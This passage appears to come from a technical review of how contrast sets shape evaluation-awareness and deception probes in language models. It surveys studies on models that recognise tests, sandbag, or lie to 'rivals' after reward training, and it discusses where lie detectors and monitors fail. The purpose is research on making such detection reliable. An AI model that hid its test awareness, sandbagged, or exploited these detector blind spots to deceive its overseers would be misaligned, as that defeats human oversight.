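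Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test itself suggests a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for models' ability to recognize tests, includes three indirect questions among its 20 because the direct ones mention evaluation. A probe avoids the problem by reading the model's activations.

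A steering vector could go further by suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, so that researchers can see how the model behaves when it mistakes a test for real use. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). According to Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), they trained a model to behave differently under evaluation and then found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour.

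### Benchmark questions against user chats

The obvious way to build a contrast set is to take evaluation texts from published benchmarks and deployment texts from records of real conversations. Benchmark questions have rigid layouts, such as a question followed by four lettered options, and users rarely write that way. Format therefore matches the label in nearly every text, so the difference between the two sets' mean activations includes almost the full effect of format.

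Test sets can have the same fault even when the training pairs do not. Nguyen and colleagues built their preferred probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from short questions about being tested, with pairs that differed only in the answer, yes or no. But they chose its layer and cut-off on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), where the evaluation items are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests. The probe's AUROC there was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation.

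Those two baselines were too weak to rule out format. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on only the words in the same SAD prompts, and its AUROC was 0.993. Words like "choices" pointed to evaluation and words like "write" to deployment. A high score on these items is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond such words, though this does not prove that the probe used them. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that their probe mistook some users' maths questions for tests.

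A model may recognise tests by their format, so format is not always a confound in studies of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* asked six models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and to explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given, compared with about 60% in models of around 12 billion. Matching prompts on format would be overmatching in a study of how these models recognise ordinary benchmarks, because it would remove a cue they report using. But developers also want to know whether a model can recognise a safety test disguised as everyday use, and a probe that responds to format can't measure that.

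### Four cells, matched lengths and leaked answers

Devbunova filled all four combinations of context and format and trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | user messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Conversational format | first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about dialogue | first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats |

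The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the original user messages 113, so a probe could have separated them by length. To prevent this, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 groups by length and drew the same number of user messages from each length range. This gave 1,076 texts of each kind with similar lengths. Devbunova did not match the other two cells this way. The rewritten messages were slightly longer than the benchmark questions, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

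DeepSeek-V3, a language model, selected the user messages that could sensibly become knowledge, science or maths questions and rewrote them in benchmark format. Some rewrites included material that a benchmark question would not contain, such as a filled-in "Answer:" field. Devbunova calls this *answer leakage* and removed it.

The standard probe, trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before the clean-up and 94% to 95% afterwards. Real benchmark questions don't come with their answers, so the leaked answers had probably made the rewrites look less like benchmarks. Without the clean-up, the format problem would have looked much milder than it was. Any probe trained on the rewrites could also easily have learned to recognise them as deployment texts from the leaked answers.

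### What the standard probe detects

The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24. The second probe was trained on texts from all four cells.

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Four-cell probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
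| User messages in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting user messages in benchmark format raised the share that the standard probe classified as evaluations from 0% to 94.5%. Within benchmark format, real benchmark questions and rewritten messages differed by only 4.3 percentage points. Length can't explain the increase, because the probe's training texts were matched for length. Formal language can't explain it either, because when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user messages in an academic tone but left them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations.

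Choosing another layer does not help. The false positive rate for reformatted user messages stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% at the five layers Devbunova lists, from layer 8 to layer 31, and the rate for conversational test items was 0% at all of them. The error comes from the training texts, and format is evidently easy to read from the activations at all five layers.

As with harm and refusal, the result shows which of two effects is larger, but the smaller one may not be zero. Devbunova therefore does not claim that Llama lacks evaluation awareness.

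The labels are also questionable. A user message turned into a question with four lettered options counts as deployment only because it came from a user, and a human reader would probably take it for a test too. The first line of a MuTual dialogue counts as evaluation because it comes from a benchmark, but without the question that normally follows, it may read like any other remark. A perfect detector of evaluation awareness might therefore make many of the same "errors" as the standard probe.

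### Whether the repaired probe learned the source

This objection is more serious for the four-cell probe. If the MuTual lines contain little to suggest a test, a probe that classifies 100% of them as evaluations must be using something else, and their source is an obvious candidate. All the conversational evaluation texts come from MuTual, and all the deployment texts, in either format, come from ShareGPT. Devbunova tested the probe on a random fifth of the texts, so it was tested on the same sources it was trained on.

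A linear probe could classify all four cells correctly without representing evaluation, by adding up separate cues. One cue might distinguish MuTual's scripted dialogue from ShareGPT messages, and another might distinguish published exam questions from DeepSeek's imitations.

Length could be one of these cues. The matching made the user messages about as long as benchmark questions, which probably widened the length gap between them and the short MuTual lines. It therefore removed length as a nuisance feature from the standard contrast but may have strengthened it in the conversational half of the larger contrast.

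Texts from new sources offer a partial check. Devbunova gave both probes 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar collection, HarmBench, and both classified every request as deployment. We would expect this result if the four-cell probe had learned to recognise its sources. It could also mean that Llama represents these requests as real ones, since many read like something a user might type. A better test would use a conversational benchmark and a chat collection that were not used to train the probe.

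In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means probes from other texts and tested them on Devbunova's four-cell dataset in ten Gemma models. The AUROC at each model's best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75, but picking the best of 25 or more layers on the test data will produce some good scores by chance. The average over all layers was only about 0.51. This gives little support to the idea that these texts share a context signal that a probe can find without learning their sources. It does not refute the four-cell probe, because the models differ from Devbunova's.

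### Pairs that share a task

Contrasting prompts can also share the same task and differ only in how they describe the situation. Heidari and colleagues took 16 such pairs from Hua and colleagues. In one pair, the model is described as talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other. Heidari and colleagues computed the difference of means in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and tested it on prompts from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

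The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The contrast pairs were matched in style, length and topic, so the direction was unlikely to pick up format from them. The result is therefore more informative than the same score from a probe trained on benchmarks and chats.

The test prompts differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. A direction for "evaluator" may overlap with one for artificial or formal text, and that overlap would be enough to separate MASK from WildChat. In the 49-billion-parameter model, the direction even changed sign between benchmarks, which a general representation of being tested should not do. With scores averaged over all tokens, its middle and late layers had an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, so they placed this honesty test on the deployment side, the opposite of the result expected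 from the cut-off and orientation set on two other benchmarks.

Even when the contrasting prompts share the same task, the wording of the framing still affects the direction. Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest deployment, and used all 36 combinations to frame identical tasks. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different framings averaged only 0.37. About 27% of the variance in direction was common to all the framings, and nearly all the rest was specific to the evaluation wording (40%) or the deployment wording (32%).

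Noël paired one evaluation framing with several deployment framings, which served as the negative texts, and correlated the resulting scores with model size in four Qwen models. The correlation ranged from 0.94 to −0.82, so a researcher could have reported that larger models are more aware of being tested, or less aware, depending only on the choice of deployment framing.

The forum post *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* combines matched tasks with crossed formats. Its author put every question into all four cells and marked evaluation or deployment with only a short phrase, so neither source nor format could reveal the label. The model was again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 24, the difference of means had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions with familiar marker phrases, but only 0.635 with new phrases, about as high as the post's controls (random directions,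 prompt length and format) could reach. Earlier layers did much better with the new phrases, with AUROCs of 0.910 at layer 8 and 0.898 at layer 12.

With this contrast set, the layer does matter. Layer 24 appears to have captured the particular phrases, while the earlier layers captured something that several phrasings share. This is the best evidence here for a signal beyond format, but it comes from one small model. The signal could also still be a response to statements about testing rather than an inference that a test is under way.

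### One ability or several

In one of eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families, Nayan and colleagues had the models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human judges, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644. On Devbunova's four-cell dataset, Llama's score fell to 0.491, and no model exceeded 0.622. Several models that had done well on the transcripts classified nearly all benchmark-format prompts as evaluations, whatever their origin, as the standard probe did.

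Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant: models that were better at spotting test transcripts changed their behaviour less when a harmful request was framed differently (rank correlation −0.79). Skill with transcripts did not correlate significantly with performance on the four-cell dataset (−0.18) or with how well a probe could read the distinction from the activations (−0.11). They conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly related things: an internal signal, a judgement that mostly follows format, and how easily rewording disturbs that judgement.

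Weak correlations can also come from unreliable measures. Noël estimated how reliably a probe score based on one pair of framings distinguishes between models. The estimates ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across three model families, where 1 is perfect reliability. Even if an unreliable measure and a perfect one measure exactly the same ability, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the reliability, which here is 0.11 to 0.51. Reliability may be higher across 37 more varied models, but the near-zero correlations with the probe scores are not enough to show that the abilities are separate.

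The claim that the internal signal survives changes of format also has a problem. In a Gemma model, three rewrites of the SAD prompts reduced the accuracy of the model's own judgements from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But these rewrites only added instructions before or after the original prompt. The questions were still multiple-choice, so a probe that relied on their vocabulary and layout would have done equally well.

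Some independent evidence supports the distinction between recognising a test and acting on it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a model fine-tuned to behave differently in tests. The researchers split the usual direction into one for recognising the situation and one for choosing an action. Steering with a recognition direction made the model act more as it did in tests, without proportionally increasing how often it mentioned them.

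### Steering results and the format explanation

Nayan and colleagues tested whether such a direction affects behaviour by adding an evaluation-minus-deployment vector to three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeating the transcript test, with random vectors for comparison.

| Steering | AUROC | Test transcripts called tests | Real transcripts called tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 78.7% | 67.1% |
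| Learned vector, towards evaluation | 0.552 | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| Random vector, same strength | 0.685 | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Learned vector, towards deployment | 0.601 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| Random vector, same strength | 0.608 | 84.9% | 78.6% |

The learned vector shifted the model's answers as expected in both directions, but it did so for test and real transcripts alike. It therefore made the model more or less likely to answer "test" without making it better at telling the two apart. A vector for benchmark format or for answering yes could have the same effect. Nayan and colleagues write that random vectors reproduced none of the effects, but in the last row the random vector lowered the AUROC almost as much as the learned one did.

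Their safety results are also hard to reconcile with a vector that represents "this is a test". Telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered their compliance with harmful requests by an average of 4.8 percentage points, but steering Llama towards evaluation raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points. Llama may differ from the average model, but the vector might also represent something other than being graded.

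Heidari and colleagues have a stronger case against the format explanation because their contrasting prompts share a format. They steered four models on MASK prompts and had another language model rate how clearly each reply showed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. Without steering, the average rating was below 0.1. Steering towards evaluation raised it by up to about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, while Qwen3-32B gave irregular results and many empty replies. A vector for multiple-choice layout would probably not make a model write about being tested.

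Adding the vector may still have introduced the subject of evaluators, which the positive texts mention, without changing what the model inferred about its situation. The steering was strong, with an added vector up to about as long as a typical activation. Heidari and colleagues used random vectors to check their probes but report none for the steering experiment. Steering towards deployment did not reliably lower the ratings, which were already close to the minimum.

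Suppression is easier to test in a model that mentions tests more often. Nayan and colleagues cite an example from *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025). Steering the reasoning model QwQ-32B in one direction raised the share of responses that expressed test awareness from 17.8% to 58.0%, while steering it in the opposite direction lowered the share to 0.8%. Abdelnabi and Salem also found that such steering can change how much models comply with harmful requests.

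Steering has been less effective at undoing sandbagging. Nguyen and colleagues told their Llama model to hide its knowledge on questions about hazardous topics, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested deployment recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model was not using its representation of evaluation to follow the instruction. If so, the failure of steering is not evidence that the direction represents format.

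The forum post reports a test of its better-controlled direction on a similar task. At layer 12, where the direction transferred well to new phrases, accuracy differed by only 1.8 percentage points between the strongest steering towards deployment and the strongest towards evaluation. Random directions could produce a difference that large (p = 0.20 against 24 random directions). At layer 24 the difference was 11.3 points, but accuracy moved the wrong way, and the effect was again indistinguishable from that of random directions. The steering was so weak that it barely altered the model's predictions on harmless prompts, and a repeat of the test at higher strengths is planned.

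## Deception and the instruction to deceive

A false answer is a lie only if the model believes the opposite, so researchers cannot identify lies just by reading a model's replies. A wrong date, for example, may be a mistake. To build most contrast sets for deception, researchers therefore choose questions that the model can answer correctly, tell it to lie in one half of the set and to be honest in the other, and use the instruction as the label. They hope that the resulting probe or vector will also work on models that deceive without being told to, which are the main concern for safety.

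### A search for truth without labels

An earlier method tried to avoid labels altogether. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and colleagues proposed, turns each yes-or-no question into a contrastive pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then looks for a probe $p$ whose outputs behave like probabilities of truth. The outputs for the two answers should add up to one, and neither should be close to one half. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, write the quantity that CCS minimises as

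$$\sum_i \Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

Knowledge satisfies both conditions, but so does any other yes-or-no property of the question. Let $h$ be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term is zero because $1 - (1 - h) = h$, and the second is zero because one of the two outputs is always zero. The formula gives the same value for truth as for the mention of an animal, so the result depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

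Farquhar and colleagues gave models film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added a distracting word, either "Banana" or "Shed", at random to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and a clustering method on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and clustering separated the prompts by the added word instead, as did CCS in many runs. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the methods predicted her opinion.

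Both texts in a pair ended in the same random word, so subtracting one from the other cancels the word's own effect but leaves the interaction, $q$ in the simple model above. "Banana" must have changed how the model represented the difference between the answers "positive" and "negative", so matching the texts within each pair did not remove the distractor.

Probes trained with correct labels still worked well in these experiments, because a random word does not help predict the label. But an instruction to lie usually changes whenever the label does, and correct labels do not prevent a probe from relying on a nuisance feature of that kind.

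### What changes along with the instruction

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the best-known probe from instructed pairs in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, which starts from Zou and colleagues' pair of instructions to play an honest or a dishonest person. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", as the reply to both instructions and train the probe to recognise which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use the end of the statement to judge whether it is true.

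Other researchers either let the model write its own answers or compare true and false answers to a single prompt. These designs differ in what else changes with the label.

| Contrast set | Instruction | Truth of the answer | Role | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inserted statement after an honest or dishonest instruction | differs | same | differs | differs, if the model adopts the role |
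| Model's own answers after such instructions | differs | differs | often differs | probably differs |
| True and false answers inserted after the same prompt | same | differs | same | unclear |
| Model's own answers when it has an incentive to lie | same | differs | same | probably differs |

In the second row, all four properties may change together, so a high score can't show which one the probe detects. In the first row, the truth of the answer stays constant, but instruction, role and intent still change together.

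Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree. Let $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ be the shares of answers that are lies under the two instructions. If each instruction accounts for half of the answers, the labels agree on a fraction

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big].$$

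A Gemma model always obeyed the instruction, so the labels for instruction and lying matched on every answer ($\gamma = 1$) and were aliased. A Llama model lied in 11.8% of its answers under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels matched on 78.5% of its answers ($\gamma = 0.785$). The other 21.5% are informative because a probe for the instruction and a probe for lying should disagree on them.

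Jayabahu used such answers to test probes that had learned to recognise the instruction. The test measured how well each probe ranked lies above truthful answers when the model had been instructed to deceive. The instruction had five wordings, and each probe was tested on one that was not in its training data. Only two wordings produced enough answers of both kinds. The AUROC was 0.607 for one, slightly better than guessing, and 0.080 for the other, where the probe almost always ranked truthful answers above lies.

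### The case for instructed pairs

Despite these problems, the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues transferred well. According to Jayabahu, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. In one scenario, a share-trading model conceals its use of inside information without being told to lie. A probe that recognised only the wording of the instruction should have failed there. The actual probe couldn't have learned to detect false statements either, since the same statements appeared in both halves of its contrast set. A natural explanation is that it detects intent to deceive.

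The probe may respond more broadly to situations that involve deception, whether or not the reply is deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe partly does this, as Jayabahu notes. Natarajan and colleagues also found that a probe built from the same instruction pair flagged many harmless replies in which the model was writing fiction.

The published detection rate was too high as well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the released code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, not from the average score of each reply. With the corrected cut-off, the probe caught 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROCs, but it matters for anyone who wants to use the probe as an alarm.

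### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues asked which choices in this recipe matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, layer, training statements and tokens, and tested them on examples from three deception datasets. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC each of the four choices explained. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

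| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Taking square roots converts these shares into typical differences in AUROC. In Gemma, changing the instruction pair typically changed AUROC about five times as much as changing the layer did ($\sqrt{70.6/2.7} \approx 5.1$).

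Many studies search over layers but use only one instruction pair. On these figures, the pair is the most important choice and the layer is a minor one. If such a study finds no usable signal at any layer, another pair might still reveal one. A strong signal may be specific to the wording, and testing more layers or retraining with new random seeds would not show this.

Searching over layers can also select one where the probe detects the instruction to deceive rather than the deception itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Goldowsky-Dill probe in Llama 3.3 70B. They usually chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out texts from the training data. For this probe, that rule would have selected layer 4 of 80, presumably because the words of the instruction are already easy to detect there. They instead used layer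 22, where the probe did best on a separate set of role-play scenarios.

Each share depends on the options the researchers tried, so the layer's 2.7% does not mean that the layer is unimportant in general. Natarajan and colleagues tested only layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42. Their 57 instruction pairs covered a much wider range, from exaggeration to forgery, and seven were controls for harmless behaviour such as joking. If the analysis included those controls, they would have increased the instruction pair's share. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used one set of instructions over a wider range of layers and found that a probe's accuracy on uninstructed lies rose from 50% at layer 20 to 87% at layer 35 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

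Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive, because the instruction mattered much more than the content of the statements. But the design would produce this pattern whatever the probe had learned. Only the instruction differs between the two halves, so most of the effect of the statements cancels. A probe that had learned role or vocabulary would depend on the instruction just as heavily.

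Another of their experiments also supports the idea. They built test data for 16 kinds of deception and checked whether the probe from the matching instruction did best. It was among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. This suggests that something about the kind of deception transfers to new wordings. But the test data also came from telling the model to deceive, so the result could reflect only the meaning of the instruction and not an intent to deceive.

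One example suggests that the default probe confuses deception with departing from a role. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A customer then asked whether Boeing had known about software faults before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

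### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Some researchers train a truth probe where the model answers honestly and then apply it where the model may deceive. If the probe's AUROC falls below 0.5, they may conclude that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu uses a simple game to show that a probe can fail this way while the truth remains readable.

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the value.

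| User and secret bit | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the two ally rows, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same. If a researcher uses only ally trials to train one probe to predict the truth and another to predict the prescribed answer, both probes receive the same activations and labels, so they are identical. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between the labels *perfect aliasing*. As with other aliased labels, the researcher cannot tell the two apart by adding more ally trials or by testing on held-out ones.

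On rival trials the two names make opposite predictions. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is the probability that $s_1$ exceeds $s_0$. As a probe for the prescribed answer, its AUROC is the probability that $s_0$ exceeds $s_1$, since the prescribed answer to a rival is 1 when the bit is 0. One of the two must happen (a tie counts half towards each), so

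$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

This follows from the labels alone and would hold for any model, so on rival trials a truth AUROC of 0.1 and a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.9 are the same finding.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and misleading rivals, training it until it lied to the rival in every test. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally trials had a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The ally-only probe's score is what we would expect from a probe that detects the prescribed answer, and its AUROC for that label was 0.994.

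A probe trained on aliased variables can follow either one. In Gemma, the ally-only probe ranked rival trials by the truth up to at least layer 16 and reversed that ranking only in later layers. In two other models, which gave rivals the same value regardless of the bit, the ally-only probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth at the final layer. What the probe tracks can therefore change with the layer or the model, and the ally trials do not show this change.

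In the comparison between 0.006 and 1.000, the probe trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, while the ally-only probe had about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The extra data alone probably does not explain the improvement, because more ally trials could not have separated the labels, but how much of the improvement comes from separating them is unknown. The method also needs labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught lying.

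The more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be reading a copy that the model carries forward, not detecting anything the model has worked out or believes. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of trial did no better than guessing up to layer 16 of Gemma but reached 1.000 in later layers, so it was probably not reading a copied token. That model was following an instruction to deceive, and in one of the two runs it lied to rivals only about half the time. Training a model with rewards for deceiving rivals about an inferred bit failed in all three attempts.

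A model may not use a bit that a probe can read from its activations. When Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

### The same trials under a refitted and a frozen probe

Researchers who compare several prompts often train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tested this practice by giving the same Llama-3.1-8B model 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. The instructions ranged from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to lie to every rival. Jayabahu trained a probe on the ally trials of one reference version and used it unchanged on the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also trained a new probe on each version's ally trials.

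On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest under the strictest instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The change was mostly in the probe, but a researcher with only the refitted probes might have reported that the strictest instruction made the model conceal the truth.

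The frozen probe is not always the better measure. When Jayabahu applied a direction from the game with a stated bit to the game with an inferred bit, the direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model, while newly trained probes reached 1.000. Using both frozen and newly trained probes helps separate a change in the model's activations from a change in what the probe has learned.

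### True and false answers from the same persona

Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing lie detectors with 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In one test, each true answer followed an ordinary assistant prompt and each false answer followed a persona prompt. In the other, both true and false answers followed the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicted whether an answer was true. The table shows AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for five detectors and the researchers' new probe.

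| What differed in the probe's training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest, same statements (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Instruction to be honest or untruthful, same statements (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Instruction and answer, read from a follow-up question about lying (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Only the answer, in pairs with a shared prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
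| Only the truth of a simple statement | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Truth of a statement, with some true answers that break the instructions (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The probes whose training data had different instructions lost the most performance when the prompt no longer revealed the label. The probes in the first two rows were trained on almost the same data, with "dishonest" in one and "untruthful" in the other, but they also process the activations differently, so the change of word alone can't explain the gap between 0.438 and 0.824.

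Keeping the prompt constant did not remove another nuisance feature, compliance with instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues gave the model sums to solve and asked for the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so the correct answer always violated the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, including the one in the fourth row, which scored 0.032. In that probe's training data, true answers had agreed with the system prompt and false ones had contradicted it, which may be why the probe treated compliance as truth.

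The new probe's training data included prompts that told the model to give the wrong answer. For each prompt, the researchers inserted a true and a false answer and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. This separates truth from compliance, and the probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test. That score is unsurprising because the training data addressed this problem, so the persona results in the table are better evidence. Other nuisance features probably remain. In Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but 0.171 when the answers shared a persona prompt.

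These tests count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A model playing a flat-earther may have no intention of deceiving anyone, so a probe for deceptive intent could be right not to flag its false statements. A probe with a low score in the table is therefore poor at detecting falsehoods but may still detect deception.

### Lies without an instruction

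Developers most need to detect lies that nobody requested, and instructed pairs are less reliable for detecting these. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide a behaviour or belief. For example, one model assumed that the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender. They followed the Goldowsky-Dill recipe to train a new probe for each model. The probes' median AUROC was 0.91 on instructed lies and 0.75 on the fine-tuned models' lies. The probe also did poorly when a system prompt made an ordinary model keep the same secret about gender, so fine-tuning was not the only cause of the drop.

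*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a wider gap for a different detector, which scored 0.90 to 1.00 on instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous ones, though the lies it missed were subtle.

Luikham compared transfer in both directions between instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For instructed deception, the system prompt stated a fact and told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to omit relevant information. For spontaneous deception, it stated a fact and gave the model a reason to hide it. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a faulty guard has led to an injury, and reporting this would bring heavy fines. Another language model then judged whether each reply was honest. The table gives the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies.

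| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with 98.0% accuracy, while probes trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with 89.3%. This gap overstates the difference in transfer, because spontaneous deception is harder for either probe to detect. Compared with probes trained on the kind of deception being tested, the transferred probes kept 98% and 96% of the accuracy, respectively. The difference was much clearer when probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. Those trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while those trained on spontaneous deception recognised 100% and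 92% of the instructed ones.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also handles the obvious cases. The contrast sets could also explain the result. A probe trained on instructed deception can get every label right by detecting the instruction, which is missing from the spontaneous scenarios. A probe trained on spontaneous deception must use some other signal, which the instructed replies may also contain.

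The 89.3% figure nevertheless counts in favour of instructed pairs. Luikham trained that probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could only learn from the instruction and whatever the model had computed in response. The probe still detected most deceptive replies in scenarios without such an instruction.

The instructed vectors mostly worked better for steering. Luikham computed difference-of-means vectors at the last prompt token, added them at the same strength and had a language model rate the deception in each reply from 0 to 100.

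| Prompts and type of deception | No steering | Instructed vector | Spontaneous vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to deceive, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to deceive, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instruction to be honest, fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instruction to be honest, omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The instructed vector was far better at producing fabrication, but the spontaneous vector was about as good or better at producing omission. In the scenarios with an incentive, random vectors left both ratings close to their original levels, so these effects are specific to the learned directions. But adding the difference between "fabricate" and "be honest" may have the same effect as telling the model to fabricate. In that case, the instructed vector's success would show that the model follows such an instruction, but not that spontaneous lies arise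 in the same way.

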